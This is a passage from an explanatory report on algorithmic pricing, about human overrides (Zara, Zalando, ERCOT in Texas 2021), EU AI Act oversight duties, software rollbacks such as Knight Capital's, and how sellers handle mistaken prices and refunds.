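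Even with plenty of data, the cap can help when something is wrong with the algorithm. For example, an algorithm with no data on competitors sets the price too high because it treats the station as the only seller. In an interview for Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, Chen suggests using the algorithm's price if it is below the market average, and the market average otherwise. The cap can also help when the algorithm assumes the wrong shape for the demand curve, because a manager who just remembers which past price earned the most makes no assumption about the shape. Finally, it can help when the data is contaminated, because a few false records can move a fitted line a long way but hardly affect a manager's rule of thumb.

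The shop's shortage shows how an override can help or hurt. With 30 units to sell, a model that assumes the constant-elasticity curve recommends a price of 20.30. The manager remembers that 14 has always earned the most and caps the price there. If demand follows the straight line, the cap raises profit from 0 to 180. If it follows the curve, the cap cuts profit from 369 to 180. By the manager's own estimate, then, the cap raises expected profit only if she thinks the model is at least slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Her experience comes from a market with full shelves, so in a shortage it may be as out of date as the model's data.

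Chen and colleagues work with linear regression and a cap that they write into the equations. A seller can use their results to work out when a sensible cap would help. The results don't cover whether real managers choose sensible caps, and the field evidence on that is mixed.

### Zara's managers and their old rule

Zara's software forecasts demand during clearance sales and recommends the markdowns that would bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Managers kept the final say, and many didn't follow the recommendations, although Zara had expected them to because it paid them in proportion to revenue.

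Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 pricing decisions from seven Zara clearance campaigns between 2010 and 2013. In the first campaign, managers followed the software 61.0 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4 per cent of the time where franchisees ran them. In a typical week, the software's median recommendation was no markdown, while managers chose a median markdown of almost 20 per cent.

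Before the software arrived, managers cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price groups to have fewer prices to set. They seem to have kept doing so afterwards. For each extra week that the stock would take to run out, the chance of a deviation rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-shop countries and 1.0 in franchises. Leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue than clearing it, but the revenue lost by clearing stock is harder to see than leftover stock.

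In 2011 Zara then added a measure of managers' revenue to their screens, which made no detectable difference to their adherence to the software. In 2012 it added the previous year's figure alongside, and adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara runs its own shops. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised test. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, but it wouldn't raise the average itself.

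The study measures whether managers followed the advice, not whether each deviation was a mistake. Revenue and adherence improved over the same years, which fits the pilot's result but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

### Experiments on overriding the system

Huelden and colleagues report two experiments in which Zalando tested how human overrides affect profit. Zalando's algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers can override it only to lower a price. At the time of the study, these overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and 15 per cent of revenue. In the experiments, the company randomly blocked overrides without telling the category managers who had proposed them.

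The first test covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. For safety, Zalando included only the half of the overrides that its own forecasts rated worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30 per cent and cut sales by 65 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. The increase is so large partly because products that kept their overrides earned little profit, and in one half of the sample they made a loss.

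The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, whether or not a manager had overridden the price. Blocking every override had no significant effect on total profit. But where the forecast rated an override above average, blocking it reduced profit on those products. Zalando could therefore use the predicted difference in margin to decide which overrides to accept.

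One weakness of the managers' pricing was that it applied the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary the discount. The managers contributed knowledge of fashion trends that was hard to put into data. Although three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, the random assignment makes the results fairly credible. But two weeks is a short test for a fashion retailer, because blocking a price cut leaves stock unsold, and the company may have to clear it later at a lower price.

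Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stock decisions. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This fits the idea that people help where data is scarce, since new products have short sales histories.

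In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants changed the demand forecast fed into the inventory algorithm, which still calculated the stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average compared with full automation. Their web appendix describes a sample of 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so new products alone can't easily explain the gain.

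It makes sense for people to correct a system's inputs and leave its outputs alone, though the two experiments don't settle this because they differed in other ways. If the shop's manager knows that a festival will bring 30 extra customers a day, she can add 30 to the demand forecast and let the software calculate the best price, which is 15.50. To set the price herself, she would have to get both the forecast and the arithmetic right.

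*Forecast value added in demand planning* pools about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and finds that human adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely than downward ones to make forecasts worse. This is a risk during a shortage, when staff will be inclined to expect a surge in demand and raise forecasts.

### Distrust, over-reliance and alarm fatigue

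These averages all come from systems that were working. Suppose overrides cost the shop 5 a day in normal times and save it 160 on a day when the stock feed is broken. They are then worth allowing if the feed breaks more than about once a month. It is better to restrict overrides on normal days and allow them more freely when an alarm goes off, so that the shop gets most of the 160 saving and avoids most of the daily cost of 5.

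Relying on human override assumes that people notice when the system is wrong, and there is some evidence that they can. Chen and colleagues describe a study of a child-protection hotline where a technical fault fed incorrect inputs into a risk score. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong.

Workload can make people trust the software too little or too much. At Zara, each extra price category in a product group made managers of the company's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from the software and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the own-shop managers fell back on the old rule while the franchise managers deferred to the software. The franchise result is statistically weak, but either reaction would be a problem in a shortage, when hundreds of prices need attention in one morning.

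Alarm fatigue makes over-reliance worse. If two real faults are mixed in with a day's 107 false alarms, a clerk who dismisses every alarm unread is right 98 per cent of the time. Telling the clerk to be more careful won't change that. The seller has to cut the number of alarms or rank them by the money at stake, largest first.

A seller can measure whether its staff are still paying attention by planting a few false prices that the system will never publish and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The seller can also test whether overrides improve on the algorithm's prices by keeping the algorithm's price in a random share of cases, as Zalando has done. Without this comparison, managers see only the results of their own decisions and may never learn whether the software would have done better.

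### Texas, February 2021

The most expensive known override of a pricing system started for a good reason but lasted too long. It happened in the Texas electricity market, where the grid operator, ERCOT, uses a fixed formula, with no machine learning, to raise the wholesale price as spare capacity shrinks. In February 2021, the formula's price ceiling was $9,000 per megawatt-hour.

During Winter Storm Uri, almost half of Texas's generating equipment froze and went offline. Early on 15 February, ERCOT ordered rolling blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing, and the grid came within five minutes of failing. The wholesale price of electricity should have been at its ceiling during the blackouts, but it fell as low as $1,200 per megawatt-hour.

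Blackouts reduce measured demand because customers without power can't draw any, much as an empty shelf reduces recorded sales. *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2024) gives a more specific explanation. ERCOT had to hold some power in reserve to stabilise the grid, and it believed that the pricing formula treated those reserves as a sign that the blackouts were over. The two explanations are compatible because the formula used spare capacity to measure scarcity, and on that day there was spare capacity only because ERCOT had disconnected customers.

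| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February, early morning | ERCOT starts the blackouts |
| 15 February, evening | The state's Public Utility Commission orders ERCOT to make prices reflect them |
| 16 February | The commission withdraws an instruction to correct earlier prices as well |
| 17 February, 11.55 p.m. | ERCOT lifts the last blackout order |
| 19 February, morning | ERCOT removes the override |

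At first the override met most of the conditions. The commission had legal authority over ERCOT, and it knew that customers had no power, which the formula didn't take into account. ERCOT carried out the order by manually entering a value that raised the price to $9,000. But the value wasn't set to expire when the blackouts ended, so it stayed in place.

Carrie Bivens of Potomac Economics, the firm that monitors the market, concluded that the price should have come down at once. In a letter quoted by Mayer Brown (2021), she wrote that ERCOT "exceeded the mandate of the Commission" by keeping the price high for another 32 hours. ERCOT argued that the grid was still in an emergency, and that high prices kept generators running and large industrial users switched off. That may have been a good reason for a new order, but the existing order referred to load "that is being shed", and ERCOT had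 stopped shedding load by midnight on 17 February.

Bivens put the extra cost to the market at $16 billion, or $500 million an hour. According to S&P Global, about $1.5 billion of this was additional charges passed to the companies that supply customers. The total is disputed, and it overstates the net losses because every dollar a buyer overpaid went to a seller, many companies both bought and sold, and many had bought power in advance at fixed prices. Those who had to buy at $9,000 still suffered real losses. The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT overcharged power companies $16 billion for electricity during winter freeze* (2021) reports that Bivens expected more companies to default and advised the commission to remove the late charges, but the commission refused.

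Luminant, a power company that both buys and sells electricity, claimed a net loss of a billion dollars and challenged the commission's orders. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers, because state law leaves prices to competition. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision on 14 June 2024 and upheld the orders. It held that the law also requires a reliable grid, and that reliability must sometimes take priority over competition. The judges declined to consider whether the high price had helped save the grid.

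The ruling was about whether the commission could issue the orders, so it did not address Bivens's objection to the last 32 hours. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the authorities can recalculate the prices but don't have to. All three commissioners had resigned after the storm, and the state later lowered the price ceiling to $5,000.

### Griddy's customers

Most Texan households had fixed rates, so the $9,000 price didn't affect their next bill. Griddy's customers, about 29,000 in all, paid a monthly fee of $9.99 plus the wholesale price with no cap, so it did affect theirs. This arrangement was cheap in normal weeks, but as the storm approached, Griddy urged them to switch to another supplier.

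At $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour, a home that uses 40 kilowatt-hours a day would have paid $360 a day for energy alone. It would have paid $480 for the 32 hours after the blackouts, compared with about $53 if the price had dropped to $1,000 per megawatt-hour. Some customers received bills for thousands of dollars, and Griddy took many payments automatically from their cards.

ERCOT barred Griddy from the market on 26 February for missing payments, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March. Under an agreement with the state's attorney general, it released about 24,000 former customers from $29 million in unpaid bills, an average of roughly $1,200 each. Customers who had already paid got no automatic refund.

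A price cap would have protected Griddy's customers, but Griddy would still have had to buy their power at $9,000 and would have run out of money sooner. The commission aimed its override at generators and industrial users, but Griddy also charged the resulting price to households that had no part in the decision, some of which had no heating. Texas has since banned household plans that pass wholesale prices straight through.

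### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

No general law requires a seller to employ someone who can override its prices. The EU's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act lists no other kind of pricing, so the requirement doesn't cover fares, groceries, electricity or car insurance. It also doesn't cover insurance pricing software that only carries out rules written by people, because the Act doesn't count such software as AI.

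Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, an insurer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

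These duties cover several of the conditions for a working override, but they don't limit how many premiums one person may oversee. They also don't require an end condition, so an insurer could satisfy Article 14 and still leave a manual premium in place for months. They don't require a written reason for each override either. The Act does require the system to log events automatically, but a log can record that someone changed a premium without recording why.

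The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but has postponed them for insurance pricing until 2 December 2027.

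## Rolling back models, data and sales

To return to normal pricing after a stop or an override, the seller must restore the software, repair the records that later models will learn from, and decide what to do about customers who bought at a wrong price. The seller can return the software to an earlier version within minutes, but goods that have left the warehouse are hard to recover.

### Versions that belong together

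The fitted numbers in a pricing model make sense only with the input definitions the seller used to fit them. Suppose a shop's old cost feed left out delivery, so the old software added 4 for delivery to a recorded cost of 4. The shop then changes the feed to include delivery and releases a new model that uses the figure of 8 unchanged. If the new model fails and the shop restores only the old one, the software adds 4 to 8, gets a cost of 12, and charges 16 instead of 14. The shop loses 40 a day even though every component works as designed.

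The shop should therefore store four things under one version number and restore them together: the model, the input definitions, the settings (such as price limits and reference prices) and the prices then in force. It needs the stored prices to replace any wrong ones that marketplaces are still showing. To test a restored version, the shop can run it on saved inputs from an earlier day and check that it reproduces that day's prices.

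Going back one version may not be enough. The shop refitted its model every night during the shortage, and every new version had the same fault. The shop has to return to the last version fitted before the first sold-out day, which may be much older than the last version before the alarm.

### Knight Capital's rollback

In 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital made a software fault worse by restoring old code without restoring the inputs that went with it. The software was an order router with fixed rules, not a pricing model. It split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled each customer's order.

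The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to 2003. That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. Knight meant this code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that determines which code the router runs.

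From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The exchange's programme hadn't opened yet, so Knight had little chance during the staged installation to see how the servers handled the programme's orders.

On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8.01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

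When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer counted filled shares and so kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers too.

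In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's case. The SEC (2013) didn't estimate how much of the trading loss came from the rollback, but found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the whole event. It also found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses whatever their cause, and staff could then have compared the eight servers.

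### Staged release with a comparison group

Knight released its code in stages but learned little from them. A stage is informative when the new software handles real business and the seller compares its results with those of an unchanged group.

Suppose a chain of 100 shops has been on a fallback price and wants to restart its model. It restores the model in ten randomly chosen shops and leaves the other ninety unchanged. Over the next week, average daily earnings per shop rise from 300 to 340 in the ten shops. They also rise to 330 in the other ninety, because deliveries have resumed. The model therefore accounts for only about 10 of the 40 gained in the ten shops.

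Even that difference of 10 could be due to chance. If each shop's daily profit varies independently with a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 10 after one day and 3.8 after a week. A difference of 10 is therefore weak evidence after one day but fairly good evidence after a week.

The chain should decide beforehand which result would end the trial, and keep some shops unchanged until it is over. If the shops share customers or stock, the chain may need a switchback experiment that alternates whole regions between the two methods. A single shop can alternate days, but its trial will take much longer.

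### Repairing the records

Restoring the software doesn't remove the false or unusual records the fault left. The seller first has to mark the affected period, starting from when the fault began. Uber took 45 days to notice the missing fare component described earlier, so marking only from when it noticed would have missed 45 days of bad records.

What to do next depends on which figures are wrong.

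| What happened | What is wrong in the records | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cost feed showed 12 instead of 8 | Cost and profit | Take the cost from invoices; keep prices and sales |
| Stock ran out | Demand | Keep the day as "at least 30" |
| Customers hoarded | Nothing, but demand was unusual | Leave the days out of the everyday model; save them for the next shortage |
| A field went missing | The lost values | Recover them from another log, or leave the records out |

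Deleting everything from a faulty period would be a mistake. When the cost feed wrongly shows 12, the shop charges 16 and sells 40 units. Those 40 sales accurately record demand at a price the shop rarely charges. They are unusually useful because the high price came from a fault and was unrelated to how busy the shop was.

Leaving out sold-out days can also distort the model. Suppose the shop receives 60 units a day and charges 14, and daily demand averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The shop sells out on about half the days. The remaining days average about 56 sales, because leaving out the sold-out days removes the days with the highest demand. The seller should therefore choose which days to leave out by cause and date, not by how much it sold.

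After correcting the records, the seller should also recalculate any figures the software derived from them. For example, five days of 30 sales each lower a 28-day average from 60 to about 55, and the last of those days stays in the average for four weeks. The seller should keep the original values in case the correction turns out to be wrong.

False data can also enter the system during a recovery exercise. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery drill, and one trading desk was still using it on Monday morning to generate automated price quotes. Unlike Knight's 2012 failure, this was a pricing failure, and it cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system to stop quoting after a trade. But the SEC found that Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

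### Why the previous model may be no better

A rollback can undo a change the seller made, but not a shock to the market. Like the current model, the previous one was trained on data from before the shock.

Suppose some of the shop's customers switched to a rival during the shortage and stayed there, so demand is now 160 − 10p. At the old model's price of 14, the shop sells 20 units and earns 120 a day. The best price is now 12, which would earn 160. The model that had averaged in 20 shortage days recommended 13.50, which would earn 137.50. Its price suits the new market better than the old model's only by luck, because it describes the old market less accurately.

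The shop can test the old model, the current one and one fitted to the repaired records by comparing their sales forecasts with actual sales on recent days with full stock. These should be days that none of the models was trained on. If the old model forecasts 60 sales at a price of 14 and the shop makes 20, restoring it won't help. If every model fails, the shop can stay on fallback pricing and alternate between 12 and 14, which would soon reveal the new demand line.

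### A pricing algorithm that backtracks

An algorithm can also undo its own conclusions one at a time. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) study a seller with unlimited stock whose customers would all pay up to the same unknown amount. The seller offers a price to one customer at a time and is told only whether each one buys. An adversary can choose up to C of the T answers to falsify.

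The algorithm keeps a price range estimated to contain the unknown amount. It checks the range by charging the price at each end. The lower price should produce a sale and the upper one should not. If either result is wrong, the algorithm goes back to the previous, wider range. If both are right, it charges the price in the middle and keeps the upper half of the range after a sale or the lower half after a refusal.

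Suppose every customer would pay up to 11.50, and the seller knows only that the amount is between 0 and 16. The seller first offers a price of 8 and the customer buys, but the software wrongly records a refusal.

| Range | Check of the two ends | Middle price | Recorded answer | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Passes | 8 | No sale (false) | 0 to 8 |
| 0 to 8 | Fails, because a customer buys at 8 | – | – | Back to 0 to 16 |
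| 0 to 16 | Passes | 8 | Sale | 8 to 16 |
| 8 to 16 | Passes | 12 | No sale | 8 to 12 |
| 8 to 12 | Passes | 10 | Sale | 10 to 12 |
| 10 to 12 | Passes | 11 | Sale | 11 to 12 |

Checks at 0 and 16, the ends of the full range, pass automatically. Without the checks, the search would have gone on to 4, 6 and 7, and then charged 7 indefinitely. Every customer would have bought, so the seller would have had no sign that it was losing 4.50 on each sale.

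The example stops at a range 1 wide, but the algorithm keeps halving until the range is 1/T of its original width. It then has to decide whether that range is reliable. If the seller knows C, the algorithm repeats the check until the range has passed C + 1 times. A wrong range needs at least one false answer for each pass, so it can't pass C + 1 times. In the example, C = 1, so the range from 11 to 12 has to pass twice before the algorithm charges 11 permanently.

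If the seller doesn't know C, the algorithm never stops checking its current price range. It usually charges the lower price and tries the upper one at random, less often the longer it has used that range. If there is an unexpected sale at the upper price, the algorithm goes back to the wider range. If it later returns to the narrower range, it tests the upper price more often.

Kalupahana and colleagues prove that the regret (lost revenue) is at most of the order of

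C + log T if the seller knows C

C + (log T)² if it doesn't

where log T is the number of halvings. The second guarantee holds with high probability, because the checks are random. An honest round of checking and halving brings the algorithm one step closer to the right range, and a round with a false answer takes it at most one step further away. Each false answer therefore costs a limited amount, however long the algorithm runs. In earlier guarantees, that cost grew slowly with T.

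The constants are large, though. For 10,000 customers and 100 false answers, the paper's lemmas add up to a possible loss of about 2,000 times the top price if the seller knows C. If the seller doesn't know C and wants 95 per cent certainty, the possible loss is over 40,000 times the top price, which is more than the seller could earn if every customer paid that price. These are worst-case bounds and the algorithm may do much better, but the paper doesn't test it.

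A real shop differs from this setting in more basic ways. Its customers would pay different amounts, so one may refuse 12 just before another accepts 14. The algorithm would treat these honest answers as contradictions, and their number would grow with every day of trading. The setting also assumes that the amount customers would pay stays fixed, which rules out hoarding. When C is known, the algorithm stops checking once it has settled on a price. If it settled on 11 and customers later became unwilling to pay that, it would keep charging 11 and sell nothing.

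Retesting old conclusions is still useful. By the fifth day of the shortage, the shop's nightly model predicted about 4 sales at the old price of 14. If the shop had gone back to 14 for one day, it would have sold 30, which would have shown that the model was wrong.

### The one-penny fault

Some sales will already have gone through at a wrong price. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, which automatically repriced goods for independent sellers on Amazon's UK site, cut some of their prices to as little as a penny. ChannelX reports that the company had a fix in place by 8 p.m. But at 11.08 p.m. it was still restoring the prices sellers had originally imported, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). It had largely finished by early Saturday.

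Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the fault to a loop in which price cuts triggered further price cuts. Such a loop could lower a price to a penny only if the seller's minimum price was missing, wrong or ignored. RepricerExpress told clients that weekend that it was still looking for the cause.

Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but it shipped some goods automatically from its own warehouses. City AM's *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* reports that the video-game seller Go2Games could stop orders from its own warehouse, but not orders for about £11,000 of goods held in Amazon's, for which customers had paid £146.59. In *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, a Guardian report republished by Manchester Digital, sellers said that orders were still going out on Monday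 afternoon, almost 72 hours after the fault. The report puts the largest losses at up to £100,000.

The loss fell on the sellers. South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch* reports that Amazon emailed them to say it would not reimburse anyone "as of now" and told them to seek compensation from the software supplier, RepricerExpress. By the Monday, RepricerExpress had apologised but offered no compensation, and some sellers had already instructed lawyers. One seller expected the company to go bust if it had to pay. Sellers entitled to compensation can therefore recover only what the supplier can afford.

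Cancelling orders also harmed some sellers. RepricerExpress said Amazon had assured it that seller accounts would not be penalised, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. But customers could still leave bad reviews, and Go2Games said its rating fell immediately. EcommerceBytes reports that some sellers lost the "Buy Box", now called the Featured Offer. It also mentions a similar penny-price fault at a repricing service in 2012 that reportedly affected 100 merchants.

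A simple hold on low-priced orders would have reduced the damage. If a seller holds any order priced at less than, say, half the reference price until a person has checked it, the seller can catch a pricing fault before the goods ship. The hold has to apply wherever the goods are stored, including in a marketplace's warehouse.

### When a seller can cancel

Whether a seller may cancel depends largely on when the contract forms. Richard Lloyd of the consumer group Which? told Channel 4 News that retailers usually don't have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, and that some companies' terms delay the contract until dispatch or even delivery. The seller's position is weaker after dispatch. Edwin Coe's *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses after glitch* says that sellers would on the face of it be bound by penny sales they had dispatched, unless they could rely on the law of mistake.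 Quoine unsuccessfully argued mistake after it reversed B2C2's trades.

In March 2003, Amazon's UK site offered a Hewlett-Packard handheld computer for £7.32. Osborne Clarke's *Latest on line price blunder story* reports that Amazon cancelled the orders on the ground that it had not yet sent the email that would form a contract. But Pinsent Masons' *Amazon.co.uk refuses orders* argues that Amazon's legal position was less safe than the company believed.

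The American retailer Buy.com paid $575,000 to settle a lawsuit over orders it had cancelled after a pricing error, according to Pinsent Masons' *Pricing error on web site costs Buy.com $575,000*. Human error had put a $588 monitor on its site at $164.50 for four days. Buy.com honoured the price for the 143 monitors it had in stock and cancelled the other orders, and about 7,000 customers sued. The settlement was worth about $82 per customer if they shared it equally. Selling each of them one monitor at the wrong price would have meant almost $3 million in discounts. Buy.com then changed its terms to reserve the right to cancel orders at an incorrect price.

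### Mistaken air fares

If an airline cancels a ticket, the customer can also lose money spent on hotels, tours and connecting flights booked around it.

US rules prohibit airlines from raising the price of a ticket once the customer has paid in full. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition on post-purchase price increase* makes an exception only for government taxes and fees. In 2012 the transport department said that the rule also applied to mistaken fares, and that it would consider contract terms unfair if they let airlines cancel such tickets. It then generally made airlines honour the mistaken fares.

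The Department of Transportation changed its approach on 8 May 2015 with its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares*. It was concerned that websites and blogs spread news of such fares so fast that an airline could sell thousands of tickets before correcting the price, and that some buyers were acting in bad faith. A few months earlier, buyers had obtained very low United Airlines fares by falsely giving Denmark as their billing country.

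Under the 2015 policy, the department won't act against an airline that cancels a mistaken fare if the airline proves the mistake, refunds the ticket and reimburses reasonable expenses that customers can document. These include non-refundable hotels, tours and visa fees. The aim is to put customers back where they were before they bought the ticket. It is unclear whether they could claim the extra cost of a replacement ticket if ordinary fares had risen in the meantime.

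The Department of Transportation called the policy temporary, pending a new rule on mistaken fares. More than eleven years later, its website still presents the notice as current policy. The department's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026), proposed in July, would withdraw nine guidance documents on fare advertising, but the mistaken-fare policy isn't among them. The rule against raising prices after purchase remains in force, so airlines depend on the department's choice not to enforce it.

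Suppose a traveller pays $196 for a flight that normally costs $1,100 and books a non-refundable hotel for $400. If the airline cancels the ticket, it returns the $196 and pays the $400. If it honours the ticket, it gives up $904, assuming it could have sold the seat at the normal price. If the seat would otherwise have stayed empty, honouring the ticket costs almost nothing.

Airlines often honour mistake fares. ConsumerAffairs' *Mistake airfares can save travelers hundreds of dollars on flights* reports that an airline accepted bookings for a $196 flight from Seattle to Tokyo. The fare-alert firm Going counted 13 mistake fares in a year, and airlines honoured 11 of them. This is a small sample, and Going benefits when people expect airlines to honour mistake fares.

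Etihad cancelled tickets in 2022 after a fault in another company's data system led it to charge some passengers only the taxes. NZ Herald's *'Fury' as airline refuses to honour $380 Sydney to Berlin fares* quotes a passenger who complained that Etihad had honoured mistaken prices in 2014. In August 2024, a coding error cut some Qantas first-class fares by up to 85 per cent for eight hours. According to Aviation24.be's *Qantas to honour discounted flights after $15,000 pricing error*, Qantas's terms allowed it to cancel, but it compromised by offering the 300 or so customers a business-class seat at no extra charge or a full refund.

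### Overcharges and underpriced orders

An overcharge is easier to put right. Suppose a faulty cost feed makes the shop charge 16 instead of 14 for a day. The 40 customers who bought each paid 2 too much, so refunds cost the shop 80. The customers keep the product, and the shop can refund them without their agreement or a right to cancel, but it needs a record of what the price should have been. As with Uber's refunds in London, the money doesn't reach the people put off by the higher price, here the 20 who would have bought at 14.

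Cancelling an underpriced order takes away something the customer has bought and may have relied on. Because of a faulty cost feed, the cost-plus rule brought in 140 orders at a price of 6. Honouring them all would lose the shop 280. If the shop cancels them and offers the product at 14 instead, up to 60 of the customers will still buy. If 60 do, the shop makes a profit of 360, so cancelling is 640 better than honouring the orders, or about 4.60 per order. Cancelling then makes sense if the cost in goodwill and staff time is lower than that.

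A small pricing error rarely justifies cancelling orders. If the shop charges 13 instead of 14, it takes 70 orders and earns 350. Cancelling those orders could gain the shop at most 10, or about 0.14 per annoyed customer.
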